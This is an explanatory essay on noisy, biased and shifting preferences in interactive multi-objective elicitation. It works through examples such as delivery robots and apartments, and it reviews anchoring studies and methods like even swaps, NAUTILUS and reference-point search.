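# Noisy, Inconsistent and Shifting Preferences in Interactive Elicitation

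## What interactive elicitation records, and four reasons an answer can mislead

Interactive preference elicitation is a way of choosing among solutions when goals conflict. Software shows a person a few candidate solutions, the person says which is better, and the software uses the answers to search for the solution that person wants most. Researchers developed these methods in the decision sciences, where they are called multiple criteria decision aiding, and in machine learning, where they are called preference learning. They have tried them on problems such as controlling city traffic and dispatching food couriers.

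The decision-maker is the person whose preferences the software tries to learn. An objective is a quantity that the decision-maker wants more or less of, and every solution has a score on every objective. By the standard test, given in *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a solution deserves consideration only if no other feasible solution scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The solutions that pass form the Pareto front. Moving along the front to improve one objective worsens another, so mathematics alone cannot pick a point on it. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, illustrate this with the Covid-19 pandemic. Sweden kept its restrictions fairly light to limit disruption to society, while the Netherlands imposed lockdowns and a curfew to protect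 its hospitals. On their account, the two governments faced the same conflicting objectives and weighed them differently.

A utility function supplies the missing ranking by turning the vector of a solution's scores into one number, which is higher for solutions the decision-maker wants more. If that function were known, finding the best solution would be ordinary optimization, but people can rarely write theirs down. Even the simplest form, a weighted sum, needs a rate of exchange between every pair of objectives that stays constant over their whole range. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, note how much mental effort it takes to provide such numbers. Preferences stated in advance can also be wrong, because the decision-maker does not yet know the problem. People find it easier to compare two concrete solutions than to specify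 a utility function.

### The loop of query, answer and update

An interactive method therefore alternates between querying the decision-maker and searching for solutions. The software presents a query, most often a choice between two solutions, and uses the answer to update its estimate of the utility function. The new estimate guides the search for further solutions, which supply the next query. This repeats until the decision-maker is satisfied or a stopping rule applies. Twelve of the 21 algorithms that Quadt and colleagues tabulate accept pairwise comparisons. In other methods, the decision-maker gives a ranking or an aspiration level, which is the value they hope to reach on an objective.

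Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, ran the loop with two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam. The researchers simulated two hours of rush hour under 256 control settings and scored each setting on eleven objectives, which covered delays and queue lengths for different directions and kinds of traffic. Removing every setting that another one dominated left 75. In the pairwise version, the expert compared the winner of each comparison with a new setting, which the software chose by balancing how good the setting was likely to be against how uncertain that estimate was. One expert answered 22 queries before saying they were satisfied, and the other answered 20.

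An interactive elicitation session records a list of choices, each showing which of two options on the screen the decision-maker picked at a particular moment. The utility function is inferred from this list using assumptions about how choices relate to preferences, and most of the difficulties in this field come from those assumptions.

### Policies as vectors of expected returns

The solutions need not be static designs. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards how to act, and what it learns is a policy: a rule that selects an action in each situation. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives a separate reward for each objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define the value of a policy π as

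V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where E stands for the average over many runs, each r is a vector with one entry per objective, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. However complicated the policy is inside, the decision-maker can compare it with others as a short list of expected returns. Policies then have a Pareto front like any other solutions, and the same loop applies to them.

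Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, trained policies of this kind for trucks on a simulated three-lane highway. Their reward vector has three entries, all measured in money: the revenue for arriving minus the cost of any collision, the cost of the driver's time, and the cost of energy. Changing the weights on these entries changes the driving style without retraining.

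The averages hide how much outcomes vary. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, describe a trip to the airport on which the road takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours after an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. The road is faster on average, at 54 minutes, but a traveller with a flight to catch may well take the subway. Hayes and colleagues apply utility to the average returns when the person cares about results over many runs, and to the outcome of each run, before averaging, when a single run matters. The two calculations lead to the same policies if the utility function is linear, but can lead to very different ones if it is not.

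### Five delivery robots

A small invented case makes the arithmetic visible. A company has five policies for a delivery robot, each with a score from 0 to 1 on speed and on energy saving, where higher is better. Suppose the decision-maker's utility is linear, with weight w on speed and the rest on energy saving:

U = w × speed + (1 − w) × energy saving.

Shao and colleagues use the same rule for any number of objectives. The person prefers one policy to another when the weighted difference between their value vectors is positive. Policy P1 is 0.15 higher than P2 in speed and 0.30 lower in energy saving, so the person prefers P1 to P2 when 0.15w > 0.30(1 − w), which gives 0.45w > 0.30, or w > 0.667. The person prefers P2 to P3 when 0.20w > 0.20(1 − w), or w > 0.5; P3 to P4 when 0.25w > 0.15(1 − w), or w > 0.375; and P4 to P5 when 0.20w > 0.10(1 − w), or w > 0.333.

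| Policy | Speed | Energy saving | Best of the five when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | above 0.667 |
| P2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | between 0.5 and 0.667 |
| P3 | 0.55 | 0.70 | between 0.375 and 0.5 |
| P4 | 0.30 | 0.85 | between 0.333 and 0.375 |
| P5 | 0.10 | 0.95 | below 0.333 |

Pathare and colleagues call these switching points corner weights. Their training procedure searches them for the weights at which a new policy would bring the largest improvement.

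Each answer puts a bound on w. A decision-maker who picks P2 over P3 has a weight above 0.5, and one who picks P2 over P1 has a weight below 0.667. If accurate, these two answers are enough to select P2, even though w could still be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.667.

At w = 0.6, however, the utilities of P1, P2 and P3 are close, at 0.62, 0.65 and 0.61. Shao and colleagues allow for such small differences with a threshold ε. If two policies differ in utility by no more than ε, the person reports that they are indistinguishable. With ε at 0.05, a decision-maker at w = 0.6 could not tell P2 from P1 or P3.

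### One surprising answer

Suppose the decision-maker has picked P2 over both P1 and P3. Those answers limit the weight w to between 0.5 and 0.667, a range in which P3 beats P4. As a check, the software offers a choice between P3 and P4, and the decision-maker picks P4. That choice requires w to be below 0.375, so no value of w fits all three answers. They form a contradiction, a set of statements that no utility function of the assumed form can satisfy together.

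The last answer can mislead the software for four reasons: a random error, a bias from the presentation, a real change of preference, or a preference formed while answering. It is also possible that the answer is sound but the assumed utility function has the wrong form. Campigotto (2010) complained in *A Reactive Search Optimization approach to interactive decision making* that researchers usually tested their methods on simulated users who had a simple, often linear, utility function, made no errors and never changed their minds.

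The most ordinary reason is random error. The weight stays at 0.6 and P3 leads P4 by 0.09, but the decision-maker misreads a column, or their judgement wavers for a moment, and they pick P4. Zintgraf and colleagues model this by adding random noise to the utility of each option before the comparison, so wrong answers become more likely as the options get closer. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes an argument for treating such variation as a separate cause, because people give inconsistent answers even when neither learning nor the order of questions has changed their taste, which points to "momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process". If so, the decision-maker will probably answer P3 when asked the same question tomorrow.

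The order, layout and wording of the options can also bias an answer. Perhaps the screen showed P5 first, and its speed of 0.10 made P4's 0.30 look fast. This would be anchoring, the pull of a starting value or first option on later answers. The decision-maker's weight is still 0.6, but the same screen shifts the answer in the same direction each time, so averaging repeated answers does not remove the error and only makes the wrong estimate look more secure. Zintgraf and colleagues showed people only achievable solutions partly because unachievable ones could bias them and raise unrealistic hopes.

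All three answers may also have been accurate when the decision-maker gave them. For example, they may have learned between the second and third queries that the depot has only two chargers, which lowered their weight on speed from 0.6 to 0.35 and made P4 the best of the five. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from robot locomotion, where fast movement may be preferable while energy is plentiful and careful movement once it runs short. Seeing the solutions can also change a decision-maker's preferences. Campigotto points out that many decision-makers discover "what is possible" only when they see actual solutions, and he calls the resulting changes preference drift. Under drift the early answers are out of date, and a method that treats the newest answer as the mistake will keep recommending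 P2 to someone who no longer wants it.

All of this assumes that the decision-maker already had a weight. They may never have thought about slow robots. Faced with P3 and P4, they think of a reason on the spot (a robot this slow might as well save the battery) and answer from it. In that case, they had no earlier preference between the two for the answer to misreport. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe this as a basic difference between their fields. Preference learning assumes that a "ground truth" generates the data, whereas multiple criteria decision aiding assumes that preferences over the alternatives do not exist beforehand and that the person and the analyst build them together.

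The form of the query can hide this case. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or the two are incomparable. The last applies when each option is better in some respect and the person cannot settle the conflict. If the query accepts only "P3" or "P4", that person has to pick one, and the data record the choice the same way as a firm preference.

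The decision-maker's answers may also be sound while the utility formula is wrong. Suppose a robot slower than 0.6 misses its delivery window, and the decision-maker's utility is the energy saving, plus 1 if the robot meets the window. The utilities of P1 to P5 are then 1.20, 1.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. The decision-maker therefore prefers P2 to P1, P2 to P3, and P4 to P3, which matches the observed answers without any slip, bias or change of mind. A linear utility function cannot reproduce these preferences because, for any w, utility rises to a single peak along the five policies and then falls, so P3 can never rank below both P2 and P4.

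An objective missing from the model has the same effect. If P3 is the noisiest robot and the decision-maker can hear it, they may reject it for a reason that neither score reflects. Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, call this a hidden objective and note that it can lead a person to choose a solution that looks dominated on the modelled scores. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) considers a person who chooses between a gamble and a sure outcome according to cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk. An analyst who assumes standard expected utility and rules out every function that conflicts with the person's answers can permanently rule out the true one.

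Asking the decision-maker about the contradiction helps to some extent. *Inconsistent judgments in sorting models* distinguishes two cases by the person's reaction. Someone who has misjudged will admit it and revise the example, while someone whose preferences the model cannot express will refuse to revise it, and then the model has to change. However, a decision-maker whose preferences have drifted will also stand by the latest answer, and so may one whom the screen layout misled, since people seldom notice such effects in themselves.

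A wrong formula and all four kinds of misleading answer appear as the same entry in the data, P4 over P3, but they call for incompatible treatments. A slip calls for giving the answer less weight, a biased answer for a new query in a different layout, and drift for dropping the older answers. A newly formed preference may need time to settle, and a wrong formula needs to be replaced.

Real sessions leave the same ambiguity. The two Amsterdam experts arrived at the same traffic setting when they ranked the settings, but at different ones when they compared pairs. They may have wanted different things from the traffic system, or one of them may have made a mistake early on. The pairwise format itself may have caused the difference. One expert began with pairs and the other with rankings, so they may also have learned something in the first task that they used in the second. Or the search may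 have ended too soon. With two participants and no access to their true utilities, Zintgraf and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

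## Choosing the starting point and the first options shown

An interactive session must open with a first solution on the screen or a first number for the decision-maker to accept or reject. The software has no information about the decision-maker yet, so this starting point is more or less arbitrary. If it also influences where the session ends, two people who want the same thing can leave with different solutions.

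Buchanan and Corner (1997), in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, tested whether this happens. They compared two methods for searching a continuous range of solutions to a problem with three objectives. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, describe the task as production scheduling and explain how each method works. With the Zionts-Wallenius method, the session begins at a fixed solution. The decision-maker chooses a direction of improvement from there, and then from each new solution, until no direction appeals. With free search, the decision-maker explores the possible solutions directly and in any order.

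The starting point significantly affected the outcome under the Zionts-Wallenius method, but not under free search. Buchanan and Corner hypothesize that the difference comes from the structure of the methods.

The five delivery robots show how a stepwise structure could keep a person near the start. Take a decision-maker with a weight of 0.6 on speed, for whom P2 is best, and suppose that losses feel 1.4 times as large as equal gains. Starting at P1, a move to P2 gains energy saving worth 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 but loses speed worth 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, which feels like 0.126, so the person stays at P1. Starting at P5, the same person accepts every step up to P2. The smallest margin is at the step from P3 to P2, where a gain of 0.12 outweighs a loss of 0.08 that feels like 0.112. The same preferences therefore lead to P1 or P2, depending on the start. In a free search, the person might look at P4,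 P1 and P2 in turn before choosing, and then no single robot serves as the baseline for losses.

The experiment gives good reason to distrust a fixed starting point, but only modest support for free search. A small effect can easily fail to reach significance, and finding a significant effect in one method but not in another does not establish that the effect differs between them. That requires testing the difference directly. The methods also differ in more than their starting points.

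### Anchors inside the questions

When a method asks for numbers instead of choices, the analyst's first suggestion can become an anchor. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, studied this in midvalue splitting, a procedure for finding how much a person values different levels of one objective. The robot example assumed that every extra 0.1 of speed was worth the same. Midvalue splitting doesn't assume this, and instead looks for the level that divides an objective's range into two parts of equal value. For rents between 700 and 1,500 euros, that level is the rent r for which a drop from 1,500 to r is worth as much as a drop from r to 700. The procedure then splits each part the same way and draws a curve through the points.

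The analyst normally proposes a value for r and adjusts it until the person agrees. Sun and colleagues had 320 people choose an apartment by rent and commuting distance, randomly assigning them to five groups that differed only in the proposals they saw. Participants in the four anchored groups considered two proposed rents and then named their own midpoint, while the fifth group named one without any proposal. The commuting questions followed the same pattern.

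| Group | Proposed rents (euros) | Midpoint for rent | Midpoint for commute | Value of the test apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low anchor | 860, then 1,020 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| No anchor | none | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Low, then high | 860, then 1,340 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| High, then low | 1,340, then 860 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| High anchor | 1,340, then 1,180 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

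The midpoints are group averages, expressed as fractions of each attribute's range from lowest to highest level. The rent midpoint differed by 0.07, or 56 euros, between the low and high anchors. The effects were medium-sized, at 0.59 standard deviations for rent and 0.42 for commuting distance. The built-in consistency check does little to detect such shifts, because it compares a person's midpoints with one another, and they still agree if the anchor shifts them all the same way.

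Sun and colleagues conclude that leaving out the anchor and supplying two opposite anchors both work. For rent, the no-anchor group and the two opposite-anchor groups averaged between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups and did not differ significantly from one another. The results for commuting distance are less clear. Both opposite-anchor groups averaged at or just below the low-anchor group, and the overall difference between the five groups narrowly missed significance.

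The last column of the table suggests that the value functions were inaccurate in every group. Before the midpoint questions, each participant had adjusted a test apartment until they liked it as much as two others, whose value the model fixed at 0.5. An accurate value function should therefore score the test apartment at 0.5 as well. Every group's average was significantly higher than 0.5, and the low-anchor group came closest. Something besides the anchors seems to have raised the scores, and the low anchor may have offset part of that increase. The remedies made the answers less extreme, but they may not have made them more accurate.

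The 2026 experiment by Sun and colleagues concerned weights. The Tradeoff procedure finds them by asking how much improvement in one objective would match a full improvement, from worst level to best, in another. The analyst usually measures everything against the most important objective. For instance, the person might say how far rent would have to fall from 1,500 euros to be worth as much as cutting the commute from 15 kilometres to 5. If v is the value of that rent reduction on a scale from 0 to 1, then

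weight of commute = v × weight of rent.

People start from the worst rent and, if they anchor on it, stop too soon. That makes v too small and gives the commute too little weight. The analyst can also work from the least important objective, asking how much shorter the commute would have to be to match a full improvement in the distance to the shops. Stopping too soon then gives the commute too much weight, because a small improvement in it seems to match the whole range of the shopping distance. In the best-worst tradeoff method, the analyst asks both sets of questions and finds the weights that fit the answers most closely.

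All 336 participants answered both sets of questions, which were about apartments described by rent, commute and distance to the shops. The objective a person ranked second got an average weight of 0.272 when the most important objective was the yardstick and 0.331 when the least important one was. The combined method gave 0.299. To see whether such differences matter, Sun and colleagues used each set of weights to rank simulated sets of five apartments. The rankings from the two one-sided versions had an average correlation of 0.69, so about one and a half of the ten pairs of apartments in each set came out in opposite orders on average.

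The errors went in the direction that anchoring predicts, which is decent evidence for anchoring. The evidence for the remedy is weaker. The combined weights come from the same answers as the one-sided ones, and with three objectives the top two combined weights necessarily fall between the one-sided estimates, whatever caused the disagreement. Nobody knows the participants' true weights, so the combined weights could be less accurate than one of the one-sided sets. The remedy also requires 2N − 3 judgments for N objectives instead of N − 1, or 17 instead of 9 for ten objectives.

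Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, found that the starting point also affected the weights students gave to objectives when choosing a means of transport. The SMART method starts by giving 10 points to the least important objective, while Swing starts by giving 100 to the most important. SMART produced lower weights than Swing for the least important objectives and higher weights for the most important ones.

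### Even swaps and the build-up of small biases

A bias too small to matter in one answer can still decide the outcome if later answers add to it. The even swaps method makes this easy to follow, because each answer changes the table that the next question uses. The analyst and the decision-maker go through these steps:

1. List the alternatives and their scores on every objective, and remove any alternative that another one dominates.
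2. Pick a reference alternative and a "measuring stick", the objective in which the person will express compensation.
3. Change another alternative's score on one objective to match the reference, and ask what change in the measuring stick would exactly make up for it.
4. Once all alternatives score the same on an objective, delete it. Continue until one alternative dominates the rest or only the measuring stick is left.

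Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin, in *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*, use an example with apartments. Apartment A costs 700 euros a month, has 30 square metres and scores 1 for condition. Apartment C costs 800 euros, has 35 square metres and scores 3. Suppose the extra space is worth 60 euros a month to the decision-maker and the better condition 70. If A had C's size and condition, the decision-maker would then find it equally attractive at 830 euros. C costs 800, so it is the right choice.

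Two biases can interfere. People tend to give extra weight to the objective in which they state their answer, an effect known as scale compatibility. They also tend to give extra weight to whatever gets worse. When A is upgraded, both biases apply to rent, since the answer is in euros and the rent goes up. If the first multiplies the weight of rent by 1.1 and the second by 1.2, the person accepts only 45 euros more rent for the space and 53 for the condition. A ends up at 798 euros and beats C. With either bias alone, A would have ended up above 800 euros and C would still have won.

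The process can also downgrade C to match A. The answer is still in euros, but the losses are in space and condition, so the two biases push the answer in opposite directions. The person asks for about 142 euros off the rent instead of 130. That lowers C's rent to 658 euros, well below A's 700, so C wins.

*Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method* (Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, 2016) reports an experiment in which people's final choices depended systematically on the order of swaps, an effect called path dependence. The paper attributes this to scale compatibility and loss aversion building up over successive swaps. The framing of the problem, the choice of model and even the formation of the project team can also affect a result, according to *Path dependence in Operational Research* (Hämäläinen and Lahtinen, 2016).

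Biases that add up along one path can cancel out along another. Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin tested this on simulated decision-makers with both biases, some of whom also made random errors. They varied the number of objectives and alternatives and counted how often each procedure reached the same choice as an unbiased process. The standard procedure, which uses one of the real alternatives as the reference, did so in 86% of cases.

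Replacing that reference with an imaginary, middling alternative raised the figure to 92%. Most apartments then gain on some objectives and lose on others, so loss aversion no longer biases the results in one direction. Adding an artificial measuring stick, such as a 60-minute commute assigned to every apartment, brought it to 94%. The analyst asks for compensation in minutes of that commute, so none of the real objectives gets the extra weight. The best procedure reached 98% but needed about twice as many swaps. It compared alternatives in pairs and restarted with the original scores after eliminating some alternatives, which discards the bias built up so far.

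For most purposes, the 94% version seems the better choice, because the other takes twice the work and a tired person may make errors that the simulation left out. The simulated people also had only the two biases that the remedies target, while real people have others, and some may find it odd to trade rent against an imaginary commute.

### Choosing a remedy when the answers are choices

In most interactive optimization queries, the decision-maker chooses between solutions, so there is no proposed number to remove, and some solution has to come first. In the Amsterdam traffic study, each new setting was compared with the current winner, which could give an early winner the advantage that P1 had in the robot example. Shuffling the first options helps when researchers average over many people, but each decision-maker still sees only one order.

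Running the search from several starting points deals with this more directly. The robot decision-maker would finish at P1 from one end and at P2 from the other, which would show that the start mattered. The software could then offer P1 and P2 side by side as a new choice, because the disagreement alone would not show which answer to trust. This requires a second session, or at least part of one. The second run is also not independent, because the person remembers the first and may steer towards the same solution to be consistent.

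Showing opposite anchors is a less demanding version of this idea. The software could show a fast, wasteful robot and a slow, economical one before asking anything. Sun and colleagues warn that people may overcorrect if a counter-anchor is too implausible, so both should probably be real solutions well inside the ends of the Pareto front. Leaving out the anchor requires no extra questions, but the person then has to answer unaided and may fall back on a private anchor, such as their current rent.

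### NAUTILUS: starting from a point that nobody wants

A more radical answer is to start away from the Pareto front, because every move between solutions on the front means giving something up. In *NAUTILUS method*, Miettinen, Eskelinen and colleagues (2010) proposed starting from a bad point so that every move is a gain. They assumed that past experience shapes what people hope for and that people react differently to gains and losses. In *NAUTILUS Framework*, Miettinen and Ruiz (2016) also cite Buchanan and Corner's experiment as a reason for the design.

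The session opens at the nadir point, which combines the worst score that each objective takes anywhere on the front. For the robots, it is a speed of 0.10 and an energy saving of 0.20. The decision-maker chooses the number of steps and indicates how to divide the improvement among the objectives, for instance by distributing 100 points. The software finds a Pareto-optimal solution f in that direction and moves part of the way towards it. With n steps left, including the current one, the next point is

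new point = ((n − 1)/n) × old point + (1/n) × f.

On the last step n is 1, so the session ends on the front. Each earlier step improves every objective. The screen also shows the range of values still reachable for each objective. In Ruiz, Sindhya and colleagues' *E-NAUTILUS* (2015), the person picks one of several intermediate points instead of stating a direction, and the software calculates the front beforehand to avoid delays.

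Suppose the person choosing a robot plans three steps and asks for equal improvement on both objectives, relative to their ranges. The software aims at P3 and moves a third of the way there, raising speed to 0.25 and energy saving to 0.37. P1 saves less energy than that and P5 is slower, so the person can no longer reach either one without going back. If they ask for equal improvement again, the next point has a speed of 0.40 and an energy saving of 0.53. This rules out P2, whose energy saving is only 0.50, even though P2 is the best robot for someone with a weight of 0.6 on speed. The session will then end at P3.

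NAUTILUS therefore removes one kind of anchor. The decision-maker never holds a Pareto-optimal solution as a status quo while considering the others, and the nadir point does not obviously favour any of them. However, the tradeoffs still appear as shrinking ranges. A decision-maker who watches those ranges closely is still weighing losses, and one who watches only the rising scores may give up good solutions without noticing. Ceyhan points out that interactive methods in general assume that the decision-maker can provide stable preference information, but here the first answers come when the decision-maker knows least about the problem.

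The nadir point may also act as an anchor. A speed of 0.40 looks good next to a nadir value of 0.10, and that could change which objective seems to need more improvement. The nadir's position is also partly arbitrary, because the exact point is hard to find and analysts often use an estimate. Ruiz and colleagues demonstrate their version of the method on an engineering problem from thermal power plants. This shows that the method is workable, but testing for anchoring would require giving comparable people different starting points and checking whether they finish in different places.

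The option to go back protects users against a bad early step. In the example, returning from the second point to the first would bring P2 within reach again, but it would also lower speed from 0.40 to 0.25 and energy saving from 0.53 to 0.37, a visible loss on both objectives. If people dislike losses as much as is assumed in NAUTILUS, many will be reluctant to go back.

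## Letting the decision-maker learn which tradeoffs are achievable

Changing direction is easier with the reference point method than with NAUTILUS. The decision-maker asks for any combination of scores, looks at the solution that comes closest, and asks again. Andrzej Wierzbicki developed the method at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization* (Wierzbicki, 1979) concludes that the requested scores can guide the search in place of weights, whether or not any solution meets them.

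In *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, Wierzbicki (1980) compares the procedure to a boss working with a staff. The boss names an aspiration level for each objective, the staff draw up a plan, and the boss accepts it or changes the levels. If the staff can't reach the levels, they get as close as they can, and if they can do better, they do. Improving on levels that can already be reached departs from satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for stopping once an outcome is good enough.

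Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, gives a prototype of the achievement function that does the staff's work:

achievement = min(qᵢ − aᵢ) + ε × Σ(qᵢ − aᵢ).

Here qᵢ is a solution's score on objective i, aᵢ is the aspiration level, and ε is a small positive number. The first term is the solution's worst result relative to the request. The software returns the solution with the highest achievement, which is usually the one whose worst result is least bad. The second term mainly breaks ties in favour of solutions that do better on the other objectives.

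Minimizing the distance to the request would not work as well. Suppose the person asks for a speed of 0.50 and an energy saving of 0.60, and a sixth robot has exactly those scores. A distance rule would return the sixth robot, because its distance is zero, even though P3 is better on both objectives. The achievement function gives the sixth robot 0 and P3 slightly more than 0.05, so it returns P3.

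Now suppose the person choosing among the five robots first asks for 0.9 on both objectives, then revises the request to a speed of 0.8 and an energy saving of 0.5.

| Policy | Largest shortfall from (0.9, 0.9) | Largest shortfall from (0.8, 0.5) | Utility at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| P2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| P3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| P4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
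| P5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

The first request returns P3 and the second returns P2. The person's utility function can stay the same throughout, with a weight of 0.6 on speed and P2 ranked first. They began by hoping for a robot excellent at everything, saw how far P3 fell short on speed, and asked for something more realistic.

Software that read each result as a preference would wrongly conclude that speed had become more important, because a preference for P2 implies a higher weight on speed than a preference for P3. In the 1998 report, Wierzbicki argues that the software should follow the reference point as an instruction and not try to "outguess its user" by modelling the user's utility.

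### A changed belief or a changed utility

A new belief about what is achievable should not change a person's choice between two options whose scores are both on the screen. With a weight of 0.6 on speed, the person picks P2 over P3 both before and after revising the request. If that weight had fallen to 0.45, they would now pick P3, by 0.63 to 0.61. Repeating a comparison is therefore a better test of whether the utility function has changed than watching the requests.

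The test has limits, since people can also change an answer by accident. Early comparisons may also reflect mistaken beliefs about what is achievable. Someone who expects to find a robot with a speed of 0.90 and an energy saving of 0.60 may pick P1 over P2 just to steer the search towards such a robot.

If only the belief has changed, the system should keep all earlier comparisons as evidence about the weight. It should store the requests separately, along with the solution each one returned and the solutions the person had seen by then. If the utility function has changed, the system should date the earlier comparisons and stop using them as evidence of the current weight. It should not delete them, because the diagnosis may be wrong.

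Belton, Branke and colleagues (2008), in *Interactive multiobjective optimization from a learning perspective*, distinguish what the decision-maker can learn from what the formal model can learn. In the robot example, the person had to discover the scores of all five robots, which the software had from the start, while the software had to learn the person's weight.

People may also have to learn their own weights. *Recommending Products When Consumers Learn Their Preference Weights* (Dzyabura and Hauser, 2019) gives the example of a car buyer who finds out on test drives that they had undervalued trunk space and overvalued sunroofs. Each car they try can change how they rate all the others, including those they have not driven, which makes it much harder to choose which one to try next. A system that always shows the car it currently rates highest may never show the one that would correct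 the buyer's weights.

This kind of learning looks like preference drift in the data, because early answers no longer predict later ones. But if the buyer is discovering a stable taste, their answers should change less with experience, which isn't necessarily true under drift.

### How people set and revise aspirations

Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990), in *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, had 72 management students in Helsinki choose a washing machine and a home. In each round, the student set aspiration levels, and the software used an achievement function to find a series of efficient options in the direction of those levels. The student picked one, which became the starting point for the next round.

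Most students realized that no option could be best on every objective. Some asked for less than the best value for each objective. Others kept the best value for one objective, probably the one they cared about most, and asked for less on the rest. In later rounds, they generally raised or lowered the levels they requested depending on how nearly the last round had met them. These findings are tentative and come partly from interviews with several students. The software also set the default first request to the best value of every objective, and many students kept that default, so their first requests may be weak evidence of what they hoped for.

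One student's washing machine session went as follows:

| Round | Aspiration levels | Machine chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $395, 50 minutes, 1.4 kWh | No. 7: $473, 65 minutes, 1.6 kWh |
| 2 | $400, 55 minutes, 1.4 kWh | No. 11: $530, 55 minutes, 1.7 kWh |
| 3 | $400, 55 minutes, 1.7 kWh | No. 8: $484, 56 minutes, 1.7 kWh |
| 4 | unchanged | No. 8 again |

The revised aspirations suggest that the student learned that a fast machine at a reasonable price uses more electricity. But the student chose machine 7 in round 1 and machine 8 in round 3, although both were on the screen each time. Learning what is available does not explain that reversal unless the student overlooked machine 8 in round 1, which is possible because the screen showed every option as points on a graph but printed exact figures only for the one under the cursor. Machine 8 may also have looked better in round 3 because the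 starting point was machine 11, which costs $46 more and is only a minute faster.

Aspirations can also lead people to solutions that no weighted sum would select. A robot scoring 0.60 on both objectives would be on the Pareto front, but for every weight either P2 or P3 has a higher weighted sum. A request for (0.9, 0.9) would return that robot, with a largest shortfall of 0.30. In the experiment by Korhonen and colleagues, 42 of 72 students ended up with a washing machine that no weighted sum would select, but only 4 of 71 ended up with such a home. A linear utility function could not explain those choices.

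Software can also tell people directly how realistic their aspirations are. *An Aspiration-Level Interactive Model for Multiple Criteria Decision Making* (Lotfi, Stewart and Zionts, 1992) describes a program that shows the share of options that meets each aspiration level and the share that meets all of them. If someone asks for a robot with a speed of at least 0.8 and an energy saving of at least 0.5, the program would show that one robot in five is fast enough, four in five save enough energy, and none does both.

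Lotfi and colleagues tested the aspiration program on 47 MBA students, who used it to choose a washing machine and a personal computer. The students also used Expert Choice, which calculates weights from judgments of importance, and then made a final choice with the full list in front of them. That choice matched the aspiration program's result for 26 students on washing machines and 27 on computers, compared with 15 and 6 for Expert Choice. This is encouraging, but the final choices are an imperfect standard, because ten students chose a computer that was dominated by another on the list.

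### Learning first and deciding later

Wierzbicki puts a learning phase before the final choice, arguing that "if we want to learn, we must postpone choice". During this phase, the software should help people experiment without requiring them to be consistent, because inconsistency is useful for learning. Once their values have settled, the software can switch to a procedure that converges on one solution.

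The decision-maker has to be able to explore quickly to learn which tradeoffs are achievable. In *Pareto navigator for interactive nonlinear multiobjective optimization* (2009), the software approximates the Pareto front from a fairly small set of Pareto-optimal solutions, and the decision-maker moves around on this approximation. A promising point still needs checking against the real problem.

Many people do not postpone the choice for long. The Helsinki students averaged 1.9 rounds for washing machines and 2.3 for homes. In *Bounded rationality and multicriteria decision aiding*, Kaliszewski (2025) describes advising a bank that was buying risk management software. The bank spent six months formulating the problem and five months on criteria and bids, but the meeting to compare the three bids lasted four hours. The board members watched an animation in which changing the weights changed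 the winning bid, and asked to have it on their own laptops. Kaliszewski concludes that there would not be enough time for long questioning about preferences, and that a simple tool for "what if" questions is more useful. This is one adviser's experience, but the board's request suggests that some people would rather explore than answer questions.

It is also hard to tell when the learning phase has ended. The Helsinki software stopped when a student left the aspiration levels unchanged. The student may have done so because their preferences had settled, or because they were tired or reluctant to give up what they had.

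### ParetoChat: exploring in ordinary language

ParetoChat, which Ceyhan presented in October 2026, lets people explore tradeoffs by typing requests. A language model turns each request into settings for an ordinary optimizer. The person can save or reject the resulting solution, or ask for one between two earlier solutions.

In one demonstration, the user asked for a balance between delivery cost and delivery time and got a solution costing 9,000 euros and taking 36 minutes. The user then asked for around 30 minutes and got one costing 25,000 euros and taking 34 minutes. The user thought this too expensive and asked for something in between, which gave 14,000 euros and 35 minutes. One fixed utility function could explain all three requests, since the user was learning how much each minute saved would cost.

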